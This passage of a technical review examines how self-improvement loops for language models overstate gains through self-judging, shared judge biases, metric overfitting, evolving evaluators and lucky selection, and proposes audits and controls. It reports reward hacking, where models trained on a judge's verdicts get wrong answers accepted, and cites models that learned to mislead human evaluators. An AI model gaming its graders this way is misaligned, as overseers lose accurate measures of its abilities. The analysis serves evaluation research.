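| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
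| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| 4B model on TruthfulQA, a factual test | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | – |

When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they got 76% to 88% right, and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. In the third row, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but few answers were wrong. The danger is therefore greatest in loops that work on tasks the model usually fails, which are also the tasks where developers most want improvement.

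### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Replacing the model's own verdicts with those of a different judge should help if judges make different mistakes. Zhou tested this by having other models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, grade the same answers. The last two columns below come from putting the acceptance rates from one of the three runs into the shared-bias model, with λ rounded to the nearest 0.05.

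| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Gain an audit would show | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% | 20 points | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 19 points | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 15 points | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% | 7 points | 0.35 |

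All of these audits would have shown a gain, although accuracy had not improved. The larger Qwen judges repeated most of the bias. Llama repeated the least, but its discrimination after training was only 0.08, so it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Requiring all three families to agree helped surprisingly little because their mistakes overlapped. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. The table also shows the mildest of the three runs. On average across the runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

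Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not improve. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If an extra "accept" vote can never cause a rejection, as with a majority or unanimity rule, the panel accepts more wrong answers as those answers become more plausible. The argument does not apply if one judge responds to something else, such as the result of running a program.

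### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself was not enough. The standard grading prompt already included that instruction, and a stronger version told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training.

The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou made the judge write its own answer first and accept the candidate's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the candidate's answer in both cases. Its own answer was right 97% of the time, so it could already solve these problems. The same change worked for the Llama judge, which then accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

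A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which is about 7% here. Developers can use this limit to test whether a judge is independent. A judge that solves 93% of the problems but accepts 72% of the wrong answers must be taking its answer from the one it was shown.

Zhou also used an independent solver as the training reward, this time without showing it the candidate's answer. Over three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the false gain, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

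The fix works only if the judge can solve the task. In a separate test, Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge pick one. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to commit to its own solution first, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 points to 23. The same rule widened the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, from 59 points to 64, because most of its solutions were wrong. If the model being trained becomes better than the judge, and the judge compares answers with its own, it will start rejecting correct ones.

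Part of the improvement may also come from extra reasoning. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge had 256 tokens to score an answer it was shown, while the independent solver had 2,048 and could reason. Reward hacking was also inconsistent in that repeat. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but didn't rise in the other two, so a single run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a loop is safe.

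Zhou trained no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and comparing answers works only where answers can match exactly. A judge can't use this method for an essay or a research plan, because there is no single answer to write down first.

### What human raters found in translation

Machine translation has no single right answer either, but researchers have used learned metrics for years and regularly collect human ratings to check them. Learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are models trained on human ratings of translations. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation.

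Developers also use these metrics to choose a system's output. The system writes many translations of a sentence, the metric scores each one using the others as stand-in references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested how choosing translations this way affects their scores on other metrics. They had Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, write 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

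| Metric used for evaluation | Ordinary output | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| XCOMET | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| CometKiwi | 81.2 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| chrF | 43.2 | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| BLEU | 44.5 | 40.2 | 39.1 |

XCOMET and CometKiwi were not used in either selection, yet both scores rose. A developer who selected with COMET and audited with XCOMET would have seen an improvement, while the overlap metrics showed a clear decline. In the three other language directions tested, even COMET and BLEURT rose together. Results were similar for language-model judges. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with the judge Prometheus 2, its score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell.

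Sentence-level scores show where the distortion comes from. When COMET was used to choose the output, COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the translation had got better or worse for about 63% of sentences. In most of the rest, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. In systems that don't use COMET, a rise of that size would normally mean human raters prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

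Using a metric only to choose training data had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million by a different metric. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics, including those based on overlap, also scored the models trained on filtered data above one trained on a random sample.

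These results leave open whether the translations had improved in ways that word overlap doesn't measure. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, answered this with human raters. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage, used a metric to choose one, and asked raters to mark the errors in that translation. The raters covered 400 passages in each of six language pairs.

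Choosing translations by MetricX cut MetricX's own error score from 1.58 to 0.66, averaged over 14 language pairs, and raised XCOMET from 82.3 to 85.5. But in the human ratings, choosing by a single metric generally did not improve on the model's ordinary output, and was sometimes significantly worse. On Chinese user reviews translated into English, choosing by MetricX raised the human error score from 2.28 to 2.93, or 29%. On manuals, it raised the score from 1.70 to 2.60, or 53%.

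One passage was about an online seller who hadn't shipped an order yet but could do so that afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both gave a better score to a fluent translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock than to the ordinary translation. A human rater gave the fluent translation 10 penalty points for inaccuracy and the ordinary one none.

COMET and CometKiwi did score the out-of-stock version lower, so the metrics had different weaknesses. When Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates on several metrics, including overlap counts, and chose the one with the best average rank, human raters found significantly fewer errors than in the ordinary output. The different weaknesses may explain why combining metrics worked better here than combining judges did in Zhou's experiment. Choosing among 128 translations is also much weaker optimisation than training a model to satisfy the whole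 panel.

Only one rater scored each translation, and all the translations came from one model. Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency and that newer models are already fluent, so the metric's errors now outweigh its benefits.

The annual WMT translation contest has run into the same problem. In 2024, a version of Tower that chose its output with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human ratings. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among outputs, and left the official ranking to human raters.

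Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the scores without human labels. Their method, MintAdjust, uses a translation's scores from other metrics to predict the COMET score it would have received without the distortion. It learns that relationship from systems that didn't use COMET to choose their output. In comparisons between Tower, which had used COMET, and other leading systems in the 2024 contest, MintAdjust's agreement with human rankings was 0.685 (1 is perfect), only slightly above plain COMET's 0.678. Two other learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, did slightly worse than COMET, at about 0.65.

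### When the judge changes between rounds

A fixed judge with a known bias at least applies the same standard to every version of the model. If the judge changes between rounds, and accepts 60% of a model's answers in round two but 70% of the same answers in round three, the score rises 10 points even though the answers haven't changed.

Even a software update can have this effect. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's translations with the same COMET model under two versions of its software. From the old version to the new one, the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862 while the English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, so subtracting a constant can't put the scores back on one scale. Both shifts are larger than the gain Pombal and colleagues got by optimising for COMET.

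Changing the prompt also changes the judge. In Zhou's coding test, a Llama judge with strict instructions underrated the programs it selected by 11 points. With more lenient instructions and the same pool of programs, it overrated the programs it selected by 72 points.

Loops that retrain or rewrite their own judge do this deliberately, and with good reason, because a model can learn to satisfy a fixed judge completely. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent wrote scientific papers for a reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so its score could no longer show which version of the agent was better.

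Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets agents and their evaluators evolve together but controls when an evaluator can change. It works as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator for a period and uses it to score all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, it tests possible replacements on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the period, a replacement takes over only if it has a higher score on those examples than the current evaluator. Ties keep the current one.
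4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and rescores old agents with the new one when it returns to them.

The score in step 3 is a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. An evaluator right on 8 of 10 examples gets 0.53, while one right on 75 of 100 gets 0.67. This guards against promoting an evaluator after a few lucky verdicts, but if each evaluator's estimate may be off by 3 points, the new evaluator could still be up to 6 points worse than the old one.

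The fixed examples make the evaluators comparable across rounds but, as Chen and colleagues point out, not the work that the evaluators grade. The agents' new proofs and papers had no human grades, so Iacob and colleagues scored them with panels of language-model graders.

For mathematical proofs, the panel had three graders, one of which had evolved alongside the prover. On 20 new olympiad problems marked from 0 to 7, the evolved prover averaged 4.33. A human-designed prover that had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems averaged 4.07. Without the evolved grader on the panel, the evolved prover lost its lead, averaging 4.03 to the human-designed prover's 4.08.

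The share of proofs with full marks shows the disagreement more clearly. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the human-designed prover's proofs. The evolved prover's own grader gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, and the other two gave them to 40% and 45%.

This looks like a shared bias, but the evolved grader may instead have recognised good work that the other two missed, since it agreed with human grades better than they did on 100 held-out proofs. The lead is also smaller than the standard error of each average, which is about 0.4 points with only 20 problems. Human grades for the evolved prover's own proofs would show which graders were right.

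The result for paper writing depended less on the system's own evaluator. A panel of four reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. Without the evolved reviewer, the rates were 44% and 26%, so most of the gap remained. But all four reviewers were language models, and no human reviewed the papers.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias in the reviewers. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, and its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, down from 84%. Equal rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, which nobody had measured.

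### Comparing the available graders

A grader's usefulness for an audit depends on which of the loop's errors it is likely to repeat.

| Grader | Errors it may share with the loop | What makes them less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as tests, simulators and proof checkers | Gaps and loopholes in the tests | Hidden tests that the loop has never used |
| Reference labels | Wrong labels, answers that leaked into training data, correct answers reached by bad reasoning | New questions and spot checks of the labels |
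| Experts | Too much trust in fluent, confident work | Time to check the content |
| Judges that solve the task first | Mistakes that the judge and the model both make | A judge that is clearly better at the task than the model |
| Judges that score the answer they are shown | Overrating plausible answers | Checks against true labels on the latest version's outputs |

Running executable tests is usually the safest way to grade the audit where the tests cover what the developers want. Chen and colleagues describe MASS, a system in which one model acts as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser. MASS improved when language models graded its work, but its results were flat on two benchmarks with executable tests. Iacob and colleagues, by contrast, did find a gain with executable tests. Their coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved under fixed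 evaluators. A lenient reviewer can't explain that gain, but it is a difference of only two of the 28 tasks, 23 passes against 21.

Reference labels can become a weak standard as models improve. In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, Gemini's ordinary translations had fewer errors than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. A grader that rewards closeness to those references could penalize a better translation.

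The loop's errors can mislead experts too. Zhou cites earlier work by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators. If the loop's judge learned from people's quick preferences, auditors who judge just as quickly may well repeat its bias. Raters who mark specific errors, as in the translation study, have to check the content.

For many open-ended tasks, the only available grader is another judge. Chen and colleagues recommend stating how that judge is related to the model and to the loop's own judge, and measuring its agreement with experts or executable checks on outputs produced after the optimisation. If the loop's own evaluator is one of the audit's graders, developers should report the result with and without it. In MedRSI, a medical system they describe, the judge was checked against expert-reviewed cases and then frozen. If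 developers can get some expert grades, it helps to have the same expert grade the old and new versions' outputs on each task, as Kovacs and colleagues did, so that the expert's strictness cancels out of the comparison.

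## How much of a reported gain is luck in selection?

Picking the version with the highest score overstates a loop's progress even if the grader never makes a mistake, because that version was probably lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### A loop in which nothing helps

Chen and colleagues analyse a loop whose proposals are all exactly as good as the starting version, so chance decides which version scores higher. The loop scores the starting version and N proposals on one fixed set of tasks, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version.

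Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and follow the same distribution. The second version has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on, because each version scored so far is equally likely to have the highest score. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

With 99 proposals, a loop that makes no real improvements would still be expected to accept about 4.2 changes, so a log showing four accepted changes, each with a higher score than the last, is consistent with no progress.

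If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected reported gain is *m* times the standard error of one score (the typical size of its chance error), where *m* is the expected maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard bell curve. With N = 99 proposals, *m* is 2.51. On 100 tasks at 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, so the loop would report a gain of about 12 points with no real improvement. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero.

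Independence is a strong assumption, because similar versions give the same answer to most questions. Much of their luck is then shared, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If any two versions are equally accurate but one is right and the other wrong on a share *q* of the *n* tasks, the expected false gain is

m × √(q / 2n)

When two unrelated versions are each right on 60% of tasks, one is right and the other wrong on 48% of tasks, which again gives a false gain of 12 points. If they differ on only 12% of tasks, the false gain halves to 6 points.

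| Proposals scored | Expected number accepted | False gain, independent errors | False gain, versions differ on 12% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 15.9 points | 7.9 points |

If the errors are perfectly correlated, no version beats another, so the loop accepts nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the case of independent errors as a reference point for real loops, not a limit. The false gain depends on the total number of candidates the loop scores, not on how it divides them into rounds. It grows slowly with that number, and quadrupling the number of tasks halves it.

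This luck can also decide which of two loops looks better. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two equally good systems and reported each one's best score on 500 questions. Choosing the best of 3 identical candidates inflated the score by 1.5 points, and choosing the best of 50 inflated it by 4.0. The system with 50 candidates beat the one with 3 in 94% of comparisons. The inflation for 50 candidates would have been about 4.9 points if their errors had been independent, but the same questions were hard for all the candidates.

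A developer can measure the false gain in a particular loop with a null control, which runs the whole loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help. The measured gain includes the effect of correlations that the formula has to assume. Rescoring a single unchanged copy would show the noise in one score but not the effect of choosing the best of many. Chen and colleagues found null controls in only 17 of 90 studies.

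### How far to discount the winner

In a real loop, some proposals help and others do harm, so the winner's lead is partly real. Hu and Tang model the measured gain of each candidate over the incumbent as

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error comes from the incumbent. If the incumbent was unlucky on the selection set, every candidate in the round seems better than it is by the same amount. The individual error is the candidate's own luck. Within a round, the true gains have a standard deviation of *s* and the individual errors one of *e*. These two numbers give the shrinkage factor, which is the same ratio of variances as in regressional Goodhart:

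h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Multiplying the winner's measured lead over the average candidate in its round by h² gives an estimate of its true lead. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

The expected overstatement of the winner's gain over the incumbent is

(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ + average shared error

where κ is the expected maximum of as many bell-curve draws as there are candidates, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. On a fresh selection set, the average shared error is zero.

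In an invented example with four candidates, the individual error is 6 points with 16 selection questions and 1.5 points with 256.

| Spread of true gains, s | Selection questions | Shrinkage factor | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 0.10 | 5.9 points |
| 2 points | 256 | 0.64 | 0.9 points |
| 7 points | 16 | 0.58 | 4.0 points |
| 7 points | 256 | 0.96 | 0.3 points |

In the first row, the candidates hardly differ in quality, and 90% of the winner's lead is luck.

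These figures are for the highest-scoring candidate in a round, whether or not the loop accepts it. Measured gains are inflated more for accepted changes, particularly when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a single proposal really lowers accuracy by 5 points and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The loop accepts it 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

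In Hu and Tang's loops, language models rewrite their own instructions, and the rewrites often made performance worse. For some runs, they scored every candidate instruction on 600 held-out questions as well as on the selection set. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for, between 75% and 100% of the first rewrites improved on a one-sentence starting instruction. But across all the tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction in use at the time. Using a stronger model to propose rewrites made little difference.

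To test the shrinkage factor, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the held-out questions into a small set for choosing a winner and a larger set for measuring its true lead. With 16 questions for choosing, the true lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 questions, the predicted ratio of true to measured lead was off by 0.06 on average. The error fell to 0.03 when they replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of true gains, which included some catastrophic rewrites. These predictions used held-out data that a loop wouldn't normally have. Estimates that used only a loop's own question-by-question scores were off by 0.10 on average, and the estimate from a single run was quite imprecise.

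### Reusing the selection questions

The model assumes fresh questions in every round, but most loops reuse one selection set, so the incumbent keeps the lucky score that got it accepted. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 50% scored 62.5% on 16 questions. A candidate with a true accuracy of 55% is better, but it will score 7.5 points lower on average unless it shares the incumbent's luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It protects the loop from some harmful changes but may also make it reject useful ones.

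Their records fit this explanation. With 16 selection questions, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 the model predicted. The model was much less accurate for individual settings. On one task, it predicted an excess of 5.9 points, but the observed excess was 1.9. Later changes had to beat an incumbent chosen on the same questions. Their measured gains were too high by 5.2 points, while the model that assumes fresh questions would have predicted 9.7.

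The errors still accumulate, because each accepted change can add more luck. After allowing for luck in the starting instruction's score, the incumbent's score with 16 questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 questions, the average excess in those later rounds was only 1.7 points.

Drawing new questions for every round avoids carrying the incumbent's luck forward, but it removes the protection that luck gave against harmful changes. If all proposals are equally harmful, a loop with fresh questions keeps accepting lucky ones, and its true quality falls while every accepted change is recorded as a gain. Hu and Tang tried fresh questions in one small experiment on TREC with three random seeds. The loop accepted twice as many changes as it did with reused questions, but its final held-out gain was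 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The fresh-question runs also had fewer usable candidates per round, so the experiment doesn't settle which practice is better.

### The preregistered study

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, writing down its design and hypotheses before the first run. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on TREC, and also ran the smaller one on GSM8K's maths problems and on Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Each loop ran for 20 rounds with four candidates per round, and they repeated every condition with eight random seeds.

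They measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The failure examples the model used to write its proposals came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the scoring. The table gives the results for the ordinary loop, which accepts any proposal with a higher score. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 selection questions | Gap, 256 selection questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
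|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop in error was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

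More selection questions also led to better instructions on TREC in seven of eight paired runs for the small model and all eight for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, and the larger question set gave better results in only four of eight pairs. Better scoring can help a loop find good proposals only if the model writes some, and no condition gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, including those with stricter rules for accepting changes.

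On Banking77, 16-question loops raised their own scores by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. A developer who saw only the loops' own scores would have thought the instructions were improving.

### Strong starting points and prompt optimisers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and a large real gain can make it hard to see that luck also contributed a lot. Hu and Tang therefore also ran loops with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. They made similar measurements on two widely used prompt optimisers, programs that automatically search for better instructions.

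GEPA examines failures on small batches of training questions and rewrites the instruction to address them. It tests promising rewrites on one fixed validation set and returns the one that scores highest. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions first, then searches among them. With both methods, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The table compares the gain on the selection or validation set with the gain on 600 held-out questions, in percentage points.

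| System and starting point | Task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
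| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Simple loop, competent instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

About half of GEPA's 38.8-point gain on TREC was real, and luck contributed to the other half. On the validation questions, the returned program scored 14.1 points above its held-out accuracy, and the starting program happened to score about 5.5 points below its own. With strong starting points and 16 questions, almost all of the reported improvement was luck.

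GEPA's real gains did not grow with more validation questions. With the budget of 1,000 scored answers used for the first three rows, it found only three candidates when it had 256 questions, because each full test used so much of the budget. In longer runs on TREC, its pool held 91 programs with 16 questions and 9 with 256, and the real gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. The wider search with 16 questions seems to have made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from with either set size, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. A small validation set may therefore be a reasonable way to search, but its score is a poor estimate of what the search achieved.

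These measurements show what a user would conclude from the validation score that the program displays. They aren't evidence that GEPA's published gains are inflated, because the GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets.

### A small audit, and its error

As a remedy, Hu and Tang set aside 64 questions that the loop never uses, and score the starting version and the current one on them. This takes 128 scored answers, a tenth of the number that a 20-round loop with 16 selection questions uses to evaluate its candidates. They tested the remedy by comparing different estimates of the gain with the gain on 300 other held-out questions. The typical errors below are root-mean-square errors, which include both bias and random variation.

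| Estimate of the gain | Extra scored answers | Average bias, 16-question loops | Typical error, 16-question loops | Typical error, 256-question loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-set scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Selection-set scores with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

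The 64-question audit removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The true gain in those runs averaged 6.2 points, so one audit of this size often can't show whether a particular run helped. It is more useful for detecting a large false gain, or when results are averaged over many runs.

The shrinkage correction, which uses only the loop's own records, also removed most of the average bias, but its errors in particular settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It subtracts too much from large real gains and too little where nothing improved. It also can't remove the luck the incumbent has accumulated on a reused set, because that luck affects all the candidates' scores together.

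For loops that use 256 selection questions, a 64-question audit is less accurate than the loop's own score. The loop's score is 1.8 points too high on average, but the audit's random error is larger than that bias, so an audit would need more questions to improve on the loop's score.

To work out how large, let *v* be the share of questions on which one version is right and the other wrong, minus the square of the gain. With *a* audit questions, answered by both versions, the 95% interval for the gain is approximately

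measured gain ± 1.96 × √(v / a)

The audit errors in the table correspond to a *v* of about 0.17. At that value, 64 questions give an interval of ± 10 points, about 260 give ± 5, and about 730 give ± 3. If the two versions answer more alike and *v* is only 0.05, about 210 questions are enough for ± 3. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

The audit works only as long as its results don't influence which version the developer keeps. Chen and colleagues point out that each time someone uses a benchmark to choose a checkpoint, they add another draw to the set from which the best score is taken. In 11 of the 90 studies they examined, the headline result was the best checkpoint's score on the evaluation benchmark itself. Testing on unused questions also doesn't remove a judge's bias.

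### Confidence intervals after a search

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that somebody chose the version before seeing its score. If a developer tests a shortlist of candidates on 500 questions, picks the best and applies the formula to its score, the interval will be centred too high and will ignore the possibility that another candidate might have won. Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN, a method that includes the choice in the calculation:

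1. Finish the search and freeze the shortlist of candidates it produced.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and randomly divide it into two parts.
3. Score all the candidates on the first part, and use those scores to give each candidate a weight.
4. Score the candidates on the second part, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat the division several times (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
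6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions many times. The calculation counts each question's effect on the candidates' weights as well as on their final scores.

None of this requires rerunning the search. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 questions, the 95% intervals contained the value being estimated 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. With ten candidates and 500 questions, the intervals were about 5.5 points wide.

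SIREN gives every candidate some weight because, if it always chose the top scorer, a small change in the questions could switch the winner when two candidates are close. The formula for the uncertainty doesn't account for that switch. In a simulation with two candidates, intervals based on the top scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for smooth weights.

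The smooth weights also mean that SIREN estimates the expected performance of a candidate picked at random according to those weights, whereas most developers would deploy the top scorer. In the main experiments, each weight was proportional to e raised to the candidate's accuracy, with accuracy written as a fraction. A candidate with 40% accuracy therefore got only about 10% more weight than one with 30%, which makes the estimate close to a plain average of the shortlist.

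Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, using two search methods and four budgets. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value for SIREN's rule, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimates averaged within 0.2 points of it. But when they compared each estimate with the fresh-data performance of its own selection rule, the average errors were almost the same, 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the difference therefore came from using different selection rules, and picking a winner on questions that the search had never used inflated its score very little.

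A simple audit is enough for a developer who plans to deploy one particular version. SIREN is more useful for comparing search methods or budgets, as long as its weighted rule resembles the way people will use the candidates. Its intervals are conditional on the finished search, so they don't include the variation from another run, which could produce a different shortlist.

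## What should the improved model be compared with?

Researchers usually compare the final version with the first on fresh tasks. If the grader is sound, a higher score shows that this one system got better. But many papers also claim that the gains built up over the rounds, or that the loop became better at making improvements, and comparing only the first and final versions can't show either.

### Five claims

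Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that a study of self-improvement might make. Two concern the improver, the part of the loop that proposes changes. An example of an improver is the code and instructions a model uses to write new candidates.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | First and final versions on tasks that played no part in any choice, with an independent grader and equal resources per task | A higher score on the loop's own signal |
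| Gains accumulate | Audit scores for the versions kept along the way, all on the same tasks | The loop's own score at each round, or an audit only at the end |
| The loop works repeatedly | Audited results from at least two full runs with the same start | Several evaluations of one final system |
| The improver got better | An earlier and a later improver applied to the same starting system with the same budget | A better final system, or an improver that can edit itself |
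| The improver's gains keep growing | The same-start comparison, repeated over several rounds | A few rounds of rising scores |

These claims are largely independent. A loop may produce a better system on every run even though quality rises and falls during the run. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims and be very useful, but it isn't getting better at improving.

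### Six controls

Other comparisons help to explain where a gain came from.

| Control | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit tasks unused for any selection | Luck and overfitting on the loop's own tasks | Often a few hundred tasks that the loop can't use |
| The same loop with shuffled feedback or useless proposals | Gains that appear without any useful information | Another run of the loop |
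| The same loop rewarded with true labels | Blaming the metric for a weakness in the loop, or the reverse | Another run, with a true label for every scored output |
| Equal compute spent on plain search or best-of-N | Gains from simply making more attempts | As much compute as the loop used |
| Repeated runs of the whole loop | One lucky run | The full price of the loop each time |
| Earlier and later improvers started from the same system | Gains that come from an easier starting point | At least two more runs, and usually several for each improver |

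In the first control, choosing which checkpoint to report and tuning a setting both count as selection. Chen and colleagues describe Athanor, a system that automates research on post-training. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

The second control, the null control, has two forms. One scores useless proposals as usual, to measure how much of the apparent gain comes from selecting proposals that scored well by luck. The other uses real proposals but shuffles the feedback, to measure how much the system improves without information about which changes worked. Such improvement could occur because almost any extra training helps.

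*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial version of the second form. Its system improves a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters by changing the model's training data, scaffold or weights, and a scheduler decides which to change next. The full system gained an average of 10.9 points over four benchmarks, compared with 7.3 when people fixed the order of changes in advance and 4.5 when a valid order was picked at random. All conditions had the same budget, and each figure is an average over five runs. Good scheduling mattered, but the random order still produced about 40% of the full system's gain. The loop tested its changes even when their order was random, so this control doesn't measure the value of that testing.

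### The same compute without the loop

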